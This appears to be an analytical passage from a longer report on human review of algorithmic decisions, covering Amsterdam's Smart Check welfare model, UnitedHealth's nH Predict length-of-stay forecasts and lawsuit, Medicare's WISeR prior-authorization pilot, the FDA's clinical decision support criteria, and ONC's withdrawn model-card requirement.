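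Some critics think governments should not use risk profiles for welfare at all. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that human review is an insufficient safeguard and that states should ban risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination also urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The EDPS takes the narrower position that authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, because a reviewer cannot fix them case by case. The Dutch nationality indicator supports this, because even if reviewers had cleared every correct claim, foreign parents would still have waited for their money more often than Dutch parents with similar claims.

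### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model that avoided these problems. City employees already screened applications for income support and passed doubtful ones to an investigator. The model, Smart Check, was meant to help with this first screening. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city cared more about keeping vulnerable people out of trouble than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

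Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, points out that investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. A flag did not lead to automatic rejection, but a wrong one could therefore do considerable harm even if the investigator later cleared the applicant.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model described earlier, in which each input has its own curve. According to The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the model used 15 criteria, none of them sensitive personal characteristics. The City of Amsterdam stated in the official Dutch register of algorithms that Smart Check would show which data had led to the label "research-worthy" (worth investigating). This would give caseworkers the reasons that the tax authority's reviewers had lacked. For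 example, if a flag was due to an income figure that the applicant had mistyped, the caseworker would know to check that figure first.

The city piloted the model in the spring and summer of 2023. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, an evaluation at the end of the year found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, also considered the early results promising. But the evaluation could not establish whether the model discriminated.

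The city then abandoned it. Fast Feed's *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a short summary of a magazine article, cites bias and doubts about whether the model was proportionate. The Digital Speaker says that an early version unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that after the developers corrected for this, the bias shifted to Dutch nationals and women. Both accounts are secondhand, and the city's own research site calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It is safer to conclude that Amsterdam could not show that the model was fair and was unwilling to use it without such evidence.

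An inconclusive result is not surprising for a short pilot. Suppose 50% of the women and 40% of the men flagged by a model turn out to have done nothing wrong. An analyst would need to follow up about 385 flagged people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A caseworker who sees a few flags a week would be very unlikely to notice it, even with a clear list of reasons for each flag.

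The list of reasons would not reveal the bias either. If the model does not use sex or nationality, neither can appear on the list, though other inputs may be correlated with them. A caseworker might see that a flag came from an applicant's income or housing situation and find it reasonable. To find a difference between groups, someone needs records of many applicants, including their sex and nationality, and permission to use those records for this purpose.

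After the city dropped Smart Check, caseworkers did the first screening, and according to The Digital Speaker they had similar biases. The city could test their decisions the same way, by having investigators examine a random sample of applications and comparing the results with the caseworkers' choices. The test would need just as many cases, and the city would have no curves to inspect if it found a difference.

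## Medicare coverage decisions and the freedom to depart from a forecast

A Dutch reviewer who was satisfied with a claim could release it whatever its score. Staff who managed nursing-home stays for the American insurer UnitedHealth say they had much less freedom, even when they could see that a patient was still too ill to leave. Their complaint concerns Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. A newer Medicare pilot, WISeR, raises a similar worry about how the government pays the companies that review treatment requests.

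### A forecast with a target attached

Many people receive their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, and it decides when to stop paying. UnitedHealth's naviHealth unit uses a program called nH Predict to forecast how long each patient will need care there. The program compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

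A forecast like this can help a family plan for the patient's return home. But it describes what usually happened to similar patients, and their stays partly reflect what insurers were willing to pay for. This patient may also have a complication that most of the others didn't.

The health news site STAT (2023) reported that naviHealth employees complained internally in 2021 that people higher up were rejecting their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections. The employees had the information and skill to question the forecast but apparently lacked the authority to depart from it.

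STAT drew on internal messages and interviews with five former employees, among others, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The company also told care coordinators to time their reviews of patients' progress so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database adds that case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the forecast length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes the 1% as an overall target and says that employees who did not follow the forecasts closely risked losing their jobs. In Allegheny County, by comparison, departing from a mandatory label required a supervisor's approval.

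In an invented example, a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a forecast of 20 days. The forecasts add up to 1,000 days, so a 1% target leaves 10 days to spare. Two patients who each need five extra days use up that allowance. If a third patient needs more time, the coordinator must miss the target or get another patient out earlier than forecast. The 3% target would have left room for six such patients. If the 1% applied to each patient separately, it would allow each one less than five extra hours.

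A target like this can also hide the tool's mistakes. If patients leave on the forecast date because the insurer stops paying, their stays will match the forecasts, however much care they needed. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that the tool was very accurate, and retraining it on those stays would reproduce the same errors.

### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the subsidiary that owns naviHealth, said in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool is a guide to help inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

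This could be formally correct even if everything the employees told STAT is true, because a doctor can make each decision under Medicare's criteria while managers discipline staff whose patients stay too long. The best evidence would be a record of how often staff departed from the forecast and what happened to them afterwards.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and that it disciplined and dismissed those who deviated from the forecasts. The suit cites STAT's investigation, so the two are not independent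 evidence.

The judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The company's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the tool's source code or data. The personnel documents are probably more useful for determining whether staff could override a forecast.

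According to the same order, a 2024 report by US Senate subcommittee staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the families' account, but it does not show that the tool caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong. Post-hospital care also includes stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and the court accepted that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those.

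No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and said the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

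### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit claim that more than 90% of appealed denials based on the tool were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People often cite the 90% figure as the tool's error rate, but it covers only denials that were appealed.

Suppose patients appeal 20 of 10,000 denials, or 0.2%, and 18 of the appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 denials. The error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.18%, if the unreviewed denials were all right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

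To narrow this range, we need to know how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong denial than a right one. Let e be the share of all denials that are wrong, s the share of appeals that succeed, and k the appeal rate for wrong denials divided by the appeal rate for right ones. If appeals always reach the correct result, then

e/(1 − e) = [s/(1 − s)] / k.

With s at 90%, the odds of success are 9 to 1, and the error rate depends entirely on k:

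| Wrong denials are this many times as likely to be appealed (k) | Share of all denials that are wrong (e) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 36 | 20% |
| 81 | 10% |

In the third row, 2,000 of the 10,000 denials are wrong. Patients appeal 18 of the wrong denials and 2 of the 8,000 correct ones.

The value of k is probably above 1, because appealing takes effort and people with strong cases have more reason to do it. Doctors and lawyers may also encourage them to appeal. But the patients who most need care may be too ill to appeal, or have nobody to help them, which would lower k. If k fell below 1, the true error rate would be higher than 90%.

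Appeals don't always reach the correct result, either. One may succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the denial may have been reasonable when the insurer made it. A reversed denial is also a mistake of the whole process that led to it, and nH Predict is only one part of that process. Patients would hardly ever appeal because a forecast was too long, so appeals don't measure how often that happens.

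Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole cover many more appeals. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients or doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed roughly 300,000 denials, or about one in ten. About 2.8 million denials were never appealed, so we don't know how many of them would have been reversed.

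### WISeR and the pay for a denial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating someone. On 1 January 2026, a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model introduced advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators, but not emergency care. Doctors can skip the advance request, but they then face a review after the procedure and before Medicare pays.

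Private contractors use AI to screen the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. Knowles (2026) notes in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that these clinicians work for the contractors. A person must therefore check a denial, while software can approve a request immediately. *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* reports that Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, told the Texas Medical Association that it approves most online requests in real time.

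This division of labour is sensible because a wrong denial can leave a patient in pain. But the contractor earns a percentage of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for records about the pilot, says contractors get nothing for a denial reversed on appeal, and that poor quality scores reduce their payments by only 5–10%.

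Even with these safeguards, a contractor can earn more from a wrong denial than from a correct approval. Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the contractor's share of savings is 10% (both figures are invented). An approval earns the contractor nothing, and a denial that stands earns it $100. If patients appeal wrong denials as often and as successfully as all denials in Medicare Advantage, about one in ten is reversed, so a wrong denial earns $90 on average. The largest quality reduction lowers that to about $81. The contractor loses this advantage if the doctor resubmits the request and gets it approved.

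That incentive applies to the company and would affect clinicians only if managers passed it on through pay, targets or workload, as naviHealth's managers allegedly did. CMS could remove the incentive by paying contractors for the cost of their reviews, as it already pays the regional contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims.

### What the records show

EFF published about 1,000 pages of official records in September 2026. They show that two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although contractors are supposed to respond within 72 hours. A month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was finished.

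*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages in October. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that these include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters by late February. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had mostly fixed the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review.

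Most of this evidence shows that the launch was badly rushed, and little of it shows whether clinicians can reject the AI's advice. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. A high denial rate is also hard to interpret, because CMS chose these procedures partly because they had been overused. EFF doubts that reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), but this has not been confirmed so far.

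Results from Texas hint that reviewers there affect decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after physician review, so more than half of the requests that initially failed were approved later. The reviewing physicians may have overruled the software, or the patients' doctors may have supplied missing documents. We can't tell which from the two percentages. CMS could find out by having contractors record the software's output, the clinician's decision and any new evidence for each case.

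### The government's case

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide too many. Officials cite an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. A patient who avoids a useless injection also avoids its risks. CMS says the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, and it planned to exempt doctors with at least 90% of their requests approved. CMS was also watching the contractors, as its letters to them show, and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay.

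These are good reasons to review some procedures in advance, but that can be done without paying the reviewer a share of the savings. A doctor who earns more by treating and a contractor that earns more by refusing have opposite biases, which may not cancel out for any particular patient. The delays are also a problem. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two.

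### Rules that protect the reviewer's judgement

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. In February 2024, CMS explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but must reassess the patient before ending coverage and may not end it based on the prediction alone. The targets that STAT reported were for 2022 and 2023, before the rule took effect. The rule does not apply to traditional Medicare, so it does not cover WISeR.

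California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It also prohibits insurers from using AI that bases such decisions solely on data about groups of patients. The law applies only to insurers that California regulates, so it does not cover WISeR or employers that fund their own health plans. Federal law also largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage.

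Both rules govern who decides and what they must consider, but neither sets a minimum time for a review. According to Potter, patients in a separate lawsuit allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. If that is true, a physician's signature on a denial may be weak evidence that the physician considered the patient's case.

Neither rule expressly stops an employer from judging staff by how closely their patients' stays match a forecast. A reviewer could reassess a patient, record the individual circumstances, and still choose the forecast date to protect their job. Other American rules address doctors' access to the basis of a forecast, but such access would not help someone who already knows the forecast is wrong.

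Federal regulations under the Affordable Care Act prohibit many private health plans from basing claim reviewers' pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely they are to support denials. The regulations do not cover Medicare, and even where they apply, an employer could defend a length-of-stay target as a measure of accuracy. Extending them to WISeR would protect individual clinicians, but their employers would still earn more from denials than from approvals.

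## American rules on showing doctors the basis of a recommendation

The naviHealth employees had reasons to think some forecasts were wrong, but say their managers would not let them act on those reasons. Two other federal rules in the United States concern an earlier step: whether a doctor can find out what a recommendation is based on. Since 2016, one has exempted some software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check its recommendations. Since January 2025, the other has required health-record software to carry a description of each predictive tool, but the government will drop that requirement on 28 December 2026.

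### The fourth criterion

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Its developer may then need clearance or approval from the FDA before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets them:

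1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

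A program that reads chest X-rays is therefore a medical device, however clearly it shows the basis for its findings. For software that meets the first three criteria, the fourth makes it a legal test whether doctors can check the basis of each recommendation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas the Cures Act gives developers a way to avoid regulation if doctors can check the output.

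"Independently" means that doctors use their own judgement, not that they have independent evidence. The basis they are shown, like most explanations, usually consists of the same data that the software used.

The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information, though its guidance is not binding and they may meet the criterion in some other way:

- **Intended use:** what the software is for, who should use it, and for which patients.
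- **Inputs:** what medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
- **Method, data and validation:** a plain account of how the software reaches its recommendations, whose data the developer used, and how well it performed in clinical studies. Doctors should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients.
- **Facts about this patient:** the relevant details of the case, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

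Only the fourth concerns the case on the screen, since the first three can be identical for every patient. It resembles the red note that helped people notice the odd flats in the pricing experiments. The FDA also wants developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid information overload, which fits the results of those experiments. It expects developers to explain even proprietary software adequately.

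A warning about missing inputs would not have caught the false zeros in Allegheny County, though, because they looked like ordinary values.

### A program that passes and a variant that fails

One of the FDA's passing examples is a program that helps doctors follow patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. It uses the patient's age and average daily steps to list options such as an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test. The failing variant below has faults taken from another FDA example, a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram.

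| Information | Version that passes | Variant that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Doctors following COPD patients, with time to think | The same |
| Inputs | Age and average daily steps, with dates and how the software collects them | Unspecified information from the medical record |
| Method, data and validation | Plain summary of how the software uses age and steps, and any validation studies | 100,000 cases from 10 sites, with no breakdown by site or type of patient |
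| Facts about this patient | Average steps over time, compared with similar patients, and the number of days with no data | None, only the list of options |

Suppose a patient wore the step counter on 20 of the last 30 days and averaged 3,000 steps on those days, while similar patients average 3,100. If the software wrongly counts the ten missing days as zeros, it calculates an average of 2,000 and may suggest a scan. The failing version shows the doctor only that suggestion, but the passing version also shows that ten days are missing, so the doctor can work out that the patient is walking about as much as expected.

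The passing version also helps in a "broken leg" case, such as when the patient has sprained an ankle. The software has no data on the injury, but a doctor who has seen the crutches and knows that the suggestion depends on step counts can discount it.

Both versions could use the same model and be equally accurate. The law allows the variant, but its developer would have to follow the rules for medical devices.

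### Why urgent decisions fail

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much information it shows, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency also says that urgency increases automation bias. The evidence for this is mixed, as explained in the first section, but even without that effect, a doctor who has no time to read an explanation can't use it to check the recommendation.

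The guidance lists alerts for sepsis and stroke as devices, so the exemption would not cover an alert like the one Hart challenged. The FDA's other examples suggest what it counts as urgent. The agency would not enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but it would if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. It would also leave alone a program that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not one that does so for back pain after an accident.

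The FDA's position is sensible in that somebody should check software when its users can't. But a device review assesses the whole system rather than the alert on the screen, and Hart did have time to question that alert. The exemption gives developers no incentive to list the readings behind an urgent alert, because the alert wouldn't qualify even if they did.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA had interpreted the same four criteria in 2022. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes the revised guidance as helpful clarification rather than a fundamental deregulatory shift.

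The FDA's treatment of urgent software has changed mostly in form. In 2022 the agency excluded such software under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute did not mention urgency. The FDA has now moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion, where the rationale is clearer because doctors may not have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. National Law Review points out that some of the old language remains under the third criterion. According to Covington, the FDA still has not defined when a decision becomes time-critical, so a developer whose software predicts what will happen next week has to guess whether the exclusion applies.

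The change that matters more to operators is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The 2022 guidance expected software to offer a list of options, which was awkward when only one made clinical sense. The FDA still interprets the law that way. One of its examples of software that would now escape enforcement is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

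This means the software doesn't have to list bad alternatives. But Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate. If the software is wrong about that, the doctor doesn't see a list that might have brought a better option to mind.

The FDA did not request public comment before the new guidance took effect. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

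### An intention to enable checking

The fourth criterion depends on what a developer intends the software to enable, and a developer can meet it without showing that doctors catch any errors. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum share of errors that doctors must catch and no limit on how often they reject correct advice. In trials with doctors and medical students, explanations often failed to help people reject wrong advice, so access to the basis of a recommendation is weak evidence that doctors will use it well.

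The FDA could ask developers who want to avoid device regulation to test whether showing doctors the basis of a recommendation helps them judge it. Doctors would review past cases with known answers, and only half of them would see the basis. The developers would then compare how often each group caught wrong recommendations and how often it overrode correct ones.

The test would be worthwhile because the exemption removes FDA review on the assumption that doctors check the program's recommendations themselves. If busy doctors accept every recommendation, neither they nor the FDA has checked them.

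Language models make the criterion harder to apply. Covington notes that the guidance does not address how medical chatbots for clinicians could qualify. The FDA wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, so a written rationale that does not match how the model reached its answer should fail the criterion. But it might be difficult for the agency or the doctor to tell whether the rationale matches.

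### A label for predictive tools

The second rule, known as HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a voluntary certification program for health-record software. Certified software supports care in more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. ONC (2024) published the rule in January 2024 to give clinical users a consistent set of facts about the algorithms they used.

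From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how its developer validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People often call such a description a model card, or compare it to a food nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

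These attributes overlap with the first three kinds of information the FDA recommends, but they include nothing about individual patients. A doctor might learn from a sepsis tool's label that the developer had tested it on very few people with kidney failure, but could not learn from it that low blood pressure had triggered a particular woman's alert, or that one of her readings was six hours old.

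A label can still help with a single case if it describes a group the patient belongs to. Suppose it gives the tool's accuracy as 90% overall but 60% for dialysis patients (again, invented figures). By the rule in the first section, a nurse then needs a ratio of catches to false overrides of only 1.5 for dialysis patients, down from 9, which is a good reason to check those alerts more closely.

Labels can also reveal problems that a list of reasons for one score would not. A 2019 study led by the Berkeley researcher Obermeyer examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. This could happen even if every input for a given patient was correct. But a hospital committee that read on a label that the tool predicted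 costs could have asked whether costs were the right thing to predict.

According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, HTI-1 also required software to export users' feedback on decision support, along with the action they took, the date and the location. A hospital could use these records to find alerts that staff kept overriding, and then investigate whether the alerts or the overrides were wrong.

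### Why ONC removed it

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began, ONC proposed to drop the source attributes, or model cards. The proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025), known as HTI-5, would also have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version removes only 14 and revises seven others. But ONC kept its plan to end the model cards.

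The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes ONC's reasons from the proposed rule. ONC argued that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes, and it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed one. It also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared, that companies outside the program sold similar tools without the same requirement, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. Healthcare Dive quotes ONC as saying it had no public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

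According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and to a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the model cards.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later. According to Nonalgorithmic, the source attributes end on 28 December.

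The proposed rule describes a lack of public evidence, but the requirement was so new that researchers had had little time to produce any. Nurses plausibly seldom open a document with 31 entries while a patient is waiting, but data on how often people opened the labels, and on what hospitals did afterwards, would have been much stronger support for removing them.

### The objections

Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some argued the label's real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and monitor their safety. If five committee members read a label once and reject a bad sepsis tool, they may protect thousands of patients whose nurses never see the label, so bedside use is a poor measure of the label's value. But ONC's statement included administrators, so supporters of the label also needed examples of committees using it.

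California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave some evidence of demand for transparency in his letter to the government in February 2026. His office had begun an inquiry into hospitals' algorithms in 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' own assessments that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally had little insight into how the models worked. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important.

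These findings show that hospitals want information, but they don't show that the 31 attributes met that need. The letter doesn't describe any hospital rejecting or changing a tool after reading its label. It does report that the coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which suggests that the labels are useful to some hospitals, but also that some labels would remain in use without a federal requirement.

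Bonta's objection about discrimination law is harder to answer. Under the Affordable Care Act, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. HTI-5 keeps that duty but ends developers' duty to provide information that would help hospitals fulfil it. ONC cites the discrimination rule as a remaining safeguard, so it is relying on hospitals to find out for themselves what is in the tools.

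Bonta also argued that if doctors found the model cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. One way would be to show a warning from the card only when it applies to the patient. For example, a sepsis alert could warn that the model was poorly tested on dialysis patients if the patient's record lists dialysis. A nurse could read this warning in a few seconds.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get it, but small rural hospitals probably have less bargaining power. Software that recommends treatment has to meet the Cures Act test to stay outside the FDA's device review, and the FDA recommends disclosing much of the same information. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes a little too far when it argues that the discrimination rule is the only remaining federal safeguard for tools outside that review. However,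 the FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale, so a developer may wrongly decide that its product is exempt without anyone noticing.

The Cures Act test offers even less protection where a tool makes no medical recommendation. Bonta's letter mentions an algorithm that the University of California San Francisco used to predict which patients would miss appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. It led staff to double-book people from poor and marginalized groups more often than others. A clerk looking at one double-booked appointment would have had no reason to suspect this pattern.
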